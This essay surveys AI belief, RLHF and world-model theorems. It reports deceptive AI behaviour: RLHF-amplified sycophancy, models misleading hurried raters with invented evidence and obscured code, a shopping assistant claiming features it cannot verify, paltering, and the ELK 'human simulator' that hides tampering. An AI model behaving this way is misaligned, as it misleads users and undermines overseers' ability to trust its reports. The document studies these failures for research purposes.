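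If the model gives 30% probability to replies such as "yes", 10% to replies such as "no", and the rest to replies that neither affirm nor deny, its degree of belief is 0.75. Under this definition, Yu and colleagues' probes measure something close to belief. The definition fails for models that can lie, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. It is also hard to apply to a model trained only on text, because such a model may give "yes" a high probability just because people usually write it.

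### Testing all four standards

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They trained linear probes on each layer's overall activations and on individual attention heads, the components that move information between words.

Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior, but coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects, which supports uniformity. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism, which requires only that a state play the basic role of a belief.

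The steering result is weaker evidence that the model uses its representation of truth than it may seem, because a large enough push can change a model's output even if the model normally relies on something else. The same representation also has to meet all the standards. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, the direction that worked across domains didn't improve answers, and those that did each worked in only one domain.

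Two other experiments come closer to showing what a truth direction does inside a model. Schouten and colleagues shifted a model's representation of a premise along the direction and found that its representation of the conclusion also shifted, as expected if the model were reasoning from the premise. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang, 2025) examines when models retract wrong answers. The models did so only when their activations marked the answer as incorrect, and steering those activations changed whether they retracted it. Yet this marking often disagreed with the same model's answers when it was asked about the facts directly. A model can therefore use a marker of truth that doesn't reflect everything it has learned.

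### Is tracking the truth enough for belief?

Hofweber and colleagues doubt that a model trained only on text has beliefs, even if it represents the world accurately. A belief is defective if it is false, but there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't. So a representation is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness. In their view, the standard set by training on text is how well the representation helps predict the data. A simpler but false model of the world would meet that standard if it predicted the text better.

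They think later training can change this. If human raters reward truthful answers, training selects internal states because they contribute to truthfulness, and truth becomes part of their function. Connecting a model to a camera or training it on text chosen because it is true might have the same effect.

Herrmann and Levinstein require less before saying that a model has beliefs. They point out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and that we still track the truth in some areas as a by-product. They think it makes sense to say that a language model has beliefs if it represents statements as true or false and uses those representations to determine what it writes, whatever its training rewarded. If no representation meets their standards well enough, they think that describing the model as having beliefs would probably not be very useful.

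The comparison with evolution is a problem for Hofweber and colleagues' argument. If the standard for an internal state comes only from the final goal of the process that shaped it, the standard for human beliefs would be reproduction. The natural reply is that our beliefs help us reproduce by being true, so truth is part of their function, just as pumping blood is the heart's function. But a model trained on text could have internal states that help it predict by being true, so the same reply would apply to them.

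An experiment could test whether such states exist. Suppose most documents in a training set repeat a false claim about how fast objects fall, while others contain measurements from which a model can work out the truth. If the model's supposed truth marker follows the popular claim, it tracks what authors say. If it follows the measurements, and altering it changes the model's predictions about new measurements, the model tracks the truth and uses it to predict text. That would support Herrmann and Levinstein's argument that a model can have beliefs without being rewarded for truthfulness.

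A second experiment could start from two copies of the same model and reward one for accurate answers and the other for answers that agree with a common misconception. Hofweber and colleagues' account would gain support if the first copy's internal states became more accurate and the second's came to follow the misconception. If only the answers changed, later training would have affected the models' output but not what their internal states track. Truth probes work to some extent on models trained only on text, including the base models that Ying and colleagues tested, so later training doesn't have to create these representations from nothing.

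Experiments could not settle the whole dispute. Hofweber and colleagues say that training on true text gives a model beliefs only if someone chose the text for its truth. Two developers could train identical networks on the same true documents, the first having chosen them for their truth and the second having picked true ones by luck. Every probe and steering experiment would give the same result on both networks, but by this standard only the first developer's network might have beliefs.

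Hofweber and colleagues also raise a doubt about their own example, human feedback. The people who rate a model's answers can reward only what they believe to be true, so training may hold the model to their opinions rather than to the truth.

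## Does training on human approval reward truth or what looks true?

A model that predicts text well repeats a popular misconception about as often as people write it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason for further training. We might want a model to know about a misconception that half of people hold, but not to assert it half the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can fix this if raters prefer the true answer, but it makes the problem worse if they prefer the false one.

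### From preferences to probabilities

The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number, r(x, y), which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))].

Two answers that people choose equally often get the same reward. If people choose one answer over the other 62% of the time, its reward is 0.5 higher.

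The developers then train the language model to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π₀),

where π₀ stands for the model's probabilities before this stage and π for its probabilities now. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the loss for text prediction. Here it penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, partly because the reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues show that the best possible result is

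π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old one times exp(r/β).

Suppose a user states a false belief. Before RLHF, the model corrects the user 60% of the time and agrees 40% of the time. Agreeing earns 0.5 more reward, and β is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, so the model ends up agreeing about 83% of the time. Raters preferred agreement in only 62% of comparisons, so training has exaggerated their preference. With β at 0.1, the model would agree 99% of the time.

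Training need not have changed what the model knows, because the formula only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the old model as a prior and approval as the evidence. On this view, the trained model gives the answers the old model would probably have given, assuming people approved of them. Real training only approximates this optimum, and it may alter what the model knows, since all its answers depend on the same weights.

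*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that the formula also describes training on rewards for correctness, and that only the source of the reward differs. The formula therefore doesn't favour agreement. In the example, if correcting the user earned 0.5 more reward, the model would do so 92% of the time.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the rater

Raters may also reward a false answer because they can't tell it is false. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, study this problem with an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose predicted video people like best. Some sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would look fine, but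 a network that predicted it correctly would need some internal information about the tampering.

The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" using the predictor's internal information. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce:

- The **direct translator** converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and answers accordingly.
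- The **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

The developers train the reporter on situations that people fully understand, so that the labels are reliable. People reach true conclusions in those situations, so both reporters give the same answers and earn the same reward. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, in which case the direct translator outputs that the diamond is gone while the human simulator outputs that it is safe.

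Adding the harder questions to the training set doesn't help if people label them incorrectly. Suppose raters get 30 of 1,000 questions wrong. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels, while the direct translator matches 970. If developers leave out the questions people can't check, the two earn equal reward, which is the best outcome for the direct translator on those questions.

Training may find a reporter that translates what the predictor has already worked out, since that may be the most natural way to answer. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, translation could be complicated and simulating a person could be easier. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator could earn this reward by using that state as a source of random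 numbers to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider plausible. Its answers would vary with the state but still not reveal the tampering.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues look for any situation in which a training method could fail, but don't estimate how often it would. But a chatbot may be closer to the worst case than most systems, because predicting text has already trained it to predict what people believe.

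### When raters favour agreement

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the conditions under which RLHF increases it. Suppose a user holds a false belief, and let p be the probability that the model agrees before training. Let A be the average of exp(r/β) over its agreeing answers and C the average over its correcting answers. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

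p(1 − p)(A − C) / Z.

In the earlier example, if a correction earns 0, then A is 7.39, C is 1 and Z is 3.56, so the probability that the model agrees rises by 0.43, from 40% to 83%. The rise is small when the model already gives the same kind of answer nearly every time, because p(1 − p) is then small. If the model agreed only 1% of the time before training, the same rewards would raise this to 7%.

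Agreement can become more common even if it earns less reward on average, because exp(r/β) gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every correction earns 0.5, while 90% of agreeing answers earn 0.3 and 10% earn 1.5, for an average of 0.42. With weak training (β = 2), agreement falls slightly, from 40% to 39.5%. With stronger training (β = 0.25), it rises to 80%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are ones that earn 1.5.

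Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards back to the people who compare the answers. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can make the reward model favour one kind over the other. If P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer in such a pair, their measure of bias is the average log-odds,

B = average of ln[P / (1 − P)].

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters accurately, agreeing answers get a higher average reward exactly when B is positive. Sufficiently weak training will then increase sycophancy. B can be negative even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. For example, if they choose it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but 5% of the time in the tenth, B is about −0.11.

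Raters might have this bias because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If they share the misconception, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

Researchers measured how often publicly available reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each question containing a mistake, they generated 64 answers that endorsed it and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with the reward models. The average score was higher for agreement on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On the rest, corrections generally scored higher. The researchers then had a program pick the highest-scoring of several answers from a model. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreement scored higher and fell on those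 where correction did.

The public reward models usually gave a true correction a higher score, which is evidence against the view that approval does not depend on truth. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) takes that view, arguing that human preferences reward fluency, helpfulness and tone, leaving a system in which "truth carries no gradient". The remaining problem is that the reward models didn't score the true correction higher on a large minority of questions.

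Shapira and colleagues propose to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = max(0, β ln(A/C)).

In the example this is 0.5, which exactly cancels the extra reward for agreeing. The model would still agree 40% of the time, since the penalty only prevents an increase. The penalty also requires developers to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably, including implied agreement. A model trained against a faulty detector may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

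### A mistaken theory of approval

A model might settle into sycophancy even if raters preferred honesty. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that treats honesty and agreement as opposite ends of one scale. If the agent believes raters approve of agreement with probability θ, it must also believe they approve of honesty with probability 1 − θ.

Suppose raters approve of 80% of honest answers and 70% of sycophantic ones. An agent that always agrees gets 70% approval, infers that honesty would get only 30%, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always answers honestly gets 80% approval, infers that agreement would get only 20%, and stays honest, so both habits are stable. In this model, honesty is the only stable habit if raters approve of more than half of honest answers and fewer than half of sycophantic ones. If they approve of fewer than half of each, the agent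 switches back and forth.

An agent that could learn the two approval rates separately would learn to be honest as long as honesty had the higher rate. Ordinary RLHF gives a model a good chance to learn both rates, because it scores several answers to the same prompt. The trap is more plausible once a model gives one kind of answer so consistently that it rarely produces the other during training.

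### Ten minutes to judge a program

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test with real raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

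For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one fitted to judgments of similar arguments and the other to users' general preferences between chatbots. For programming, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model, so they imitated raters by rewarding a program for passing the two easiest tests available. They based this on a pilot study in which raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

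Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each reading answer they were given, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. The students could write their own tests and run the programs. All the raters earned more for correct judgments and did not know which outputs came from a model trained with RLHF.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Rater error before RLHF | Rater error after RLHF |
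|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' answers were barely more correct than before training, so the extra approval went mostly to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward model, raters approved 65.1% of wrong answers on the reading task, up from 41.0%. Some of the trained models' arguments cited invented or carefully selected evidence. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that raters looked for.

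The raters were limited mainly by time and effort. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers for the reading task, and the full set of tests for each program averaged 34. A tool for running tests did not help much if raters tried only a few easy cases. The programming result also depends on a reward that the researchers designed to be as lenient as a hurried rater, though its scores matched individual raters' judgments almost as well as those judgments matched each other.

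### An assistant that says yes

Wen and colleagues couldn't easily tell whether their models had the right answer available. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues controlled this by deciding what the shopping assistant could see. They started with 1,200 conversations in which a customer wanted a product with a particular feature. For each conversation, they took the cheapest of the three products and made three versions of the assistant's information table, in which that product's feature was present, absent, or not specified.

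They ran these 3,600 conversations with Llama-3-8b before and after training it on the simulated customers' satisfaction. Another language model classified what the assistant claimed about the feature. Each cell in the table gives the rate before training, then after.

| Assistant's information | Says the feature is present | Says it is uncertain | Says the feature is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
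| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Before training, when the assistant told a customer that the product had the feature, its table supported the claim in 73% of cases. After training, the table supported it in only 39%. Cramér's V, which measures the association between the assistant's information and its claim from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.575 to 0.269. The assistant's claims still tracked the truth to some extent, since it was less likely to say yes when it could see that the feature was absent.

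To find out whether the claims had also become detached from the model's beliefs, Liang and colleagues defined a "Bullshit Index". Let p be the probability that the model assigns to a statement, and let y be 1 if it claims the statement is true and 0 if it claims it is false. The index is

BI = 1 − |r|, with r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false, σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Suppose a model believes two statements with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.1. If it affirms the first two and denies the others, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, as a consistent liar would, r is −1 and the index is still 0. If it affirms one statement from each pair and denies the other, the index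 is 1. Training raised the assistant's index by 0.285.

A model's index can rise even if its beliefs still determine every claim it makes. Suppose those beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the model answers yes whenever its belief is above 0.5, its index is 0.13, but lowering that threshold to 0.05 raises the index to 0.62. Approval training could cause such a rise by making the model answer yes on weaker evidence.

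The measure of belief is also weak. Liang and colleagues asked the model the question in multiple-choice form and used the probability it gave to the first token of its reply. That is another output of the same model, so training on approval could change it too. The first token also may not match what the model would say in a full answer. The experiment therefore shows clearly that the assistant's claims became less dependent on the information it received, but it is less certain that its beliefs stayed the same.

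The trained assistant also misled customers with true statements, a practice known as paltering. An example is praising an investment fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Liang and colleagues scored each purchase from −1, for a product that did not meet the customer's needs, to 1, for the cheapest one that did. Paltering lowered this score by an estimated 0.49 before training and 0.89 afterwards. A penalty applied only to false statements would not cover paltering.

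These effects were large in the setting where the assistant had been trained, but misleading language increased much less in other settings. On a separate test covering 100 kinds of assistant, for instance, the four types of misleading language the researchers counted rose by about 8% to 10%.

### Judging after the consequences are known

A customer who rates the assistant at the end of the conversation is rating a prediction of how the purchase will turn out. The assistant can improve the rating by changing the prediction, without improving the purchase. In *RLHS*, Liang and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by delaying the feedback:

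1. The customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy.
2. A separate language model simulates the outcome, for example whether the television turns out to have 8K resolution.
3. The customer rates the assistant after learning the outcome.

The assistant can still influence what the customer buys, but not whether the product has the feature. The simulated outcomes may contain mistakes, but the assistant has no incentive to create them because they don't depend on what it says.

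The researchers then tested the assistants on 200 people. Half used an assistant trained on immediate ratings and half used one trained on delayed ratings.

| Result | Immediate ratings | Delayed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
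| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants were about equally popular at first, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would not have detected the difference.

Delayed feedback helps only if the outcome reveals the mistake. In this study, people who didn't buy a product received no further information, so an assistant that talked them out of a suitable one would not have lost any approval. Delayed feedback also wouldn't help in the SmartVault if people never discovered that the diamond was gone.

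For some tasks, raters can check an answer immediately because they have the source. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that in tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. RLHF usually follows training on good example answers, so training on approval may not account for all of the improvement. But the results are hard to reconcile with the claim that training on preferences always makes models less truthful.

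Raters of InstructGPT's summaries could compare each claim with the text. Raters in the shopping experiment couldn't see the table, and those in Wen and colleagues' experiment had little time to check. When raters prefer what looks true, giving them the facts and enough time to use them can lead them to prefer what is true. This doesn't help when a rater knows the truth but still prefers to hear something else.

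### Sycophancy in deployed models

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

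OpenAI's checks before the release had relied partly on the same kind of approval. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and the company had no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users. The company has since said it will test for sycophancy in its reviews.

The episode fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because the people who give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings also wrote the prompts. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described the ratings data only as a likely contributor, so the episode doesn't isolate the effect of those ratings.

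Sycophancy remains common in more recent models. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a March 2026 *Science* study in which Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues compared 11 models with people on requests for personal advice. People said that the user had acted rightly 39% of the time, and the models' average was 49 percentage points higher. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of about 2,000 stories from an online forum whose members had mostly judged the writer to be in the wrong.

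In the same study, 2,405 people took part in experiments with sycophantic and less sycophantic models. After one conversation with a sycophantic model, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were more willing to use it again. Training on users' approval would therefore reward sycophancy, even if no user asked for it. Much of this advice concerns who behaved badly in a quarrel, where there may be no agreed fact to track, so the figures don't measure how often models endorse factual errors.

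Other kinds of falsehood have become rarer. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports that Stanford University researchers retested known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models almost never invented references. Three weaknesses had become worse, including sycophancy. One plausible reason for the difference is that anyone can look up a reference, and people dislike finding a fake one.

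## Must an agent that reaches many goals know how its world works?

A false answer can earn a rater's approval, but persuasion doesn't help when reward depends on what an agent brings about in its environment, such as getting a robot through a locked door. It seems hard to do well at such tasks without knowing how the environment responds to actions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks disagreed, proposing that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour can come from reacting to what one perceives, without representing the world at all. Several theorems now specify conditions under which reacting in this way is not enough to succeed.

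### Every good regulator

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to prove that a good regulator needs a model of the system it regulates. A regulator is anything that acts to keep an outcome steady, such as a thermostat or an airport's control tower. The system's state and the regulator's action together determine the outcome. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the outcome's entropy, or unpredictability.

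Suppose that in one state of the system, a thermostat sometimes makes the room warm and sometimes makes it cool. It isn't optimal, because it could make the outcome more predictable by always producing whichever temperature is more common overall. An optimal regulator's actions in any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator uses only one of them. Its action is then a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby count this as a model of the system.

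That is a very weak kind of model, because the function can be constant. If a closed valve keeps the water level in a tank steady in any weather, a regulator that always keeps the valve closed is optimal. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, this regulator is a model of the weather, though it contains no information about the weather. They also concede that some optimal regulators are not models, but these are more complicated than necessary.

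Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state perfectly, so it never has to infer that state. In his repaired version, the regulator gets information in two stages. It first receives evidence about the system and stores a summary. Later it learns which problem it must solve, and must then act on the summary alone.

For example, suppose a driver hears a morning forecast that a bridge will be closed with probability p. Driving to the bridge and finding it closed would add an hour to the trip. Later the driver learns how many minutes a detour would add that day, and should take it if that number is less than 60p. If the detour always adds 30 minutes, the driver only needs to remember whether p was above 0.5. But if it could add anything from 0 to 60 minutes, the driver has to remember p itself, because for any two values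 of p there is some detour length at which the best choice differs.

Wentworth proves in general that if the later problems are varied enough, a regulator that always acts optimally and stores as little as possible must store the probabilities of the system's states, in some encoding. Real agents rarely meet either the optimality or the minimal-storage condition.

### Goals, depth and failure rates

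In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for agents that often fail. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, P. The agent can see which state it is in and can reach every state from every other. They define a world model as a set of estimates of these probabilities with a known limit on their error.

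The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. A goal can also offer a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine, which takes many steps, or find an engineer. A goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

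An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible robot would reach a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, this robot must reach it at least 60% of the time.

The proof uses a series of bets to find P. Suppose a robot tries to grip a slippery part, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3. Its goal is to make ten attempts and get the outcome it bet on with its first action, either at most r successes or more than r. It can't change how often the grip works, so its only real decision is which outcome to bet on.

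| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

The best robot chooses "more than r" up to r = 2 and "at most r" from r = 3. An observer who sees it switch there can infer, without seeing any attempts, that P is between about 0.26 and 0.36. More attempts would narrow the range.

A robot with δ = 0.5 may choose the worse alternative if it is at least half as likely as the better one. This lets it choose either way at r = 2 and r = 3, but it still has to choose correctly at r = 1 and r = 4. Failures therefore blur the point where the robot switches without hiding it completely. In general, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

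√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

With n = 101 and P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.071 for an optimal agent and 0.10 for one with δ = 0.5. An agent with δ = 0.9 also has an error of at most 0.071 if it succeeds at goals of depth 1,001.

The guarantee is weak for rare events, even though a rare event may be the one that matters most. With P = 0.01, n = 101 and no failures, the limit on the error is 0.014. That is larger than P, so even a capable agent might treat the event as impossible. To bring the limit down to a tenth of P, the goals would have to be almost 20,000 sub-goals deep.

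### Immediate outcomes

Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal for every goal that concerns only the next state, its choices are compatible with any value between 0 and 1 for a given transition probability. Suppose one lever opens a door 20% of the time and another 10% of the time. An agent that wants the door open right away pulls the first lever, and it would do the same if the figures were 90% and 80%. It has to know which lever is more likely to work, but not how likely. The actual probabilities start to matter when the agent has to compare a long plan that uses a lever with one that doesn't.

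They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, using agents trained on increasing amounts of experience. They recovered a model of the environment from each agent's choices. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee of accuracy. The recovered models' average error was still low, and it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals. This suggests that good average performance may be enough to recover an accurate model, at least in a small environment.

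### Randomised choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem covers only agents that see everything and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions but requires δ to be below 0.5. An agent that chooses between the two alternatives by coin toss succeeds half the time, whatever P is. That is always at least half the best possible chance of success, so an agent can reach δ = 0.5 without knowing anything about P.

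More surprisingly, the theorem still holds for an agent that can't see which state it is in. The goals have no time limit, so a blind robot that moves at random will eventually make all ten attempts, though it may not realise when it has reached the goal. It only has to choose the more likely alternative at the start, which requires knowing P.

This works because the goals refer to the true states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. This matters for training because a grader can often set goals only in terms of what it observes, such as the SmartVault's camera footage.

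*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also allows randomised choices and hidden states, and requires the agent to perform well on average instead of on every goal. Suppose an agent bets on whether an event will happen. If the event has a 90% chance and the agent bets the wrong way 5% of the time, it loses 4.4% of the best possible success rate. If the event has a 51% chance, an agent that always bets the wrong way loses only 3.9%. To do well on average, an agent therefore has to get the lopsided bets right, but not the close ones.

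A single even bet also shows only which outcome the agent considers more likely, because the agent makes the same choice whether it puts the probability at 60% or 90%. To find the agent's probability, Nayebi has it choose between betting on the event and entering lotteries with various known chances of winning, much as the driver compares the bridge with detours of various lengths.

The same reasoning applies to memory. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but one bet is clearly right after the first and the opposite bet is clearly right after the second. An agent that stores both histories as the same memory must bet badly after at least one of them. If no goal ever depends on the difference, the agent loses nothing by forgetting it.

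### How much success is realistic?

The error in the first theorem shrinks to zero as n grows, if δ stays fixed. But small weaknesses build up over long goals. If a robot has 99% of the best possible chance at one kind of step, it has only 37% of the best chance at a goal that needs the step 100 times, and almost none at one that needs it 1,000 times. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that for any non-optimal agent that looks only at the current state, no failure rate below 1 holds for goals of every depth.

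They therefore assess each transition separately, using goals that depend on no other probability. An agent might know exactly how a login page works but be wrong about a page it never needs. For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.01, their bound on the error is 0.008, while the earlier bound is 0.071. Their procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can confirm that an agent's choices fit a known environment, but it can't help anyone learn about an unknown one.

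### When the environment changes

New goals in a fixed environment don't require an agent to know everything about cause and effect. Suppose an agent decides whether to send a fire engine, and its records show that alarms and fires go together. It can't tell from the records alone whether fires set off alarms or alarms start fires, but it can ordinarily predict fires from alarms either way. If someone disconnects all the alarms, though, an agent that believes alarms start fires will conclude that there are no more fires and keep the engines at the station.

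Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a version of this idea in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. Their theorem covers an agent whose environment changes through interventions on single variables, such as disconnecting an alarm, or through random mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows what has changed, and its decision doesn't affect the environment. In almost all such problems, if the agent decides optimally after every one of these changes, one can work out from its decisions the causal structure and probabilities of everything that influences its reward. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the error in the recovered model is roughly proportional to the shortfall.

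The proof resembles the one with the robot's bets. The researcher mixes different changes in varying proportions and looks for the point where the agent's decision switches. A converse also holds, since an agent with an accurate causal model has enough information to decide well after any of these changes.

Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same environment. Neither kind of success guarantees that an agent knows what would have happened if it had acted differently. Suppose half of patients would recover if they all took a drug, and half would recover if none did. An agent needs only these figures to predict the effect of treatment on the recovery rate, but it can't tell from them whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. The drug might do nothing, or it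 might cure some patients and harm as many others.

### Does the agent consult a model?

These theorems concern what an observer could calculate from an agent's choices. If the grip worked 60% of the time instead of 30%, a successful robot would have to choose differently for some goals. Its choices therefore track the probability, in the sense used here. But the robot need not keep a separate record of the probability and look it up, because a table listing the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorems.

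Richens and colleagues accept this, saying that the theorem proves the agent's policy encodes a model but doesn't show that the agent uses one to plan. The edits to Othello-GPT's internal board directly tested whether the network used it, and the theorem includes no such test. The method can also miss an agent's knowledge, because an agent that understands its environment but plans badly will fail at many goals.

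An agent that can handle every goal couldn't realistically rely on a complete table of answers. According to Cifuentes, the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so a network of limited size would have to compute most of its answers from something more compact. A very general agent is therefore likely to have a reusable model. The argument is weaker for the agents that training produces, because the proof needs only about n goals for each transition, and a network might handle those with separate rules.

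Like Good's theorem, this one gives no particular reason to expect honest reporting. A robot whose bets reveal that the grip works 30% of the time might still say "90%" when asked, if its trainers reward confidence.

### When there is only one goal

Training often rewards a single goal, such as winning a game. An agent may then need to know only about the part of the world that affects that reward. Many reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each state, which is the total reward the agent can expect from there on. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if using either one to update these estimates always gives the same result for a given set of policies and value functions.

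Suppose an action takes a robot to a red room 70% of the time and a blue room 30% of the time, and each room is worth 5 points. A model in which the action always leads to the red room still gives the right value, 5. In a second task, the red room is worth 8 points and the blue room 2. The action is now worth 6.2 points on average, but the faulty model gives 8.

Each new value function adds an equation that the model's probabilities must satisfy. With 20 possible next states, it takes about 20 independent value functions to determine all the probabilities for an action. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and value functions can only reduce the set of adequate models, until nothing but the true one remains. The theorems about general agents and the water-hole example support the same conclusion. If a grader gives the reward, the grader is part of the environment too, and the agent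 has to model whatever about the grader affects the reward.

### MuZero's learned model

DeepMind's MuZero, which plays Go, chess and shogi better than any human, learns a model of this kind. The model turns the current position into a list of numbers and predicts how a move would change them. MuZero trains it to predict rewards, values and the moves that MuZero's search selects, but not what the board or screen will look like. *Proper Value Equivalence (2021)* proves that a simplified version of this training loss limits how far the model can be from value equivalence.

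In practice, MuZero's model falls well short of value equivalence. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained agents to balance a pole, land a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander and play Breakout, where a paddle bounces a ball at bricks. The agents' models predicted rewards accurately over a few steps, but were less accurate over longer sequences of actions and over sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

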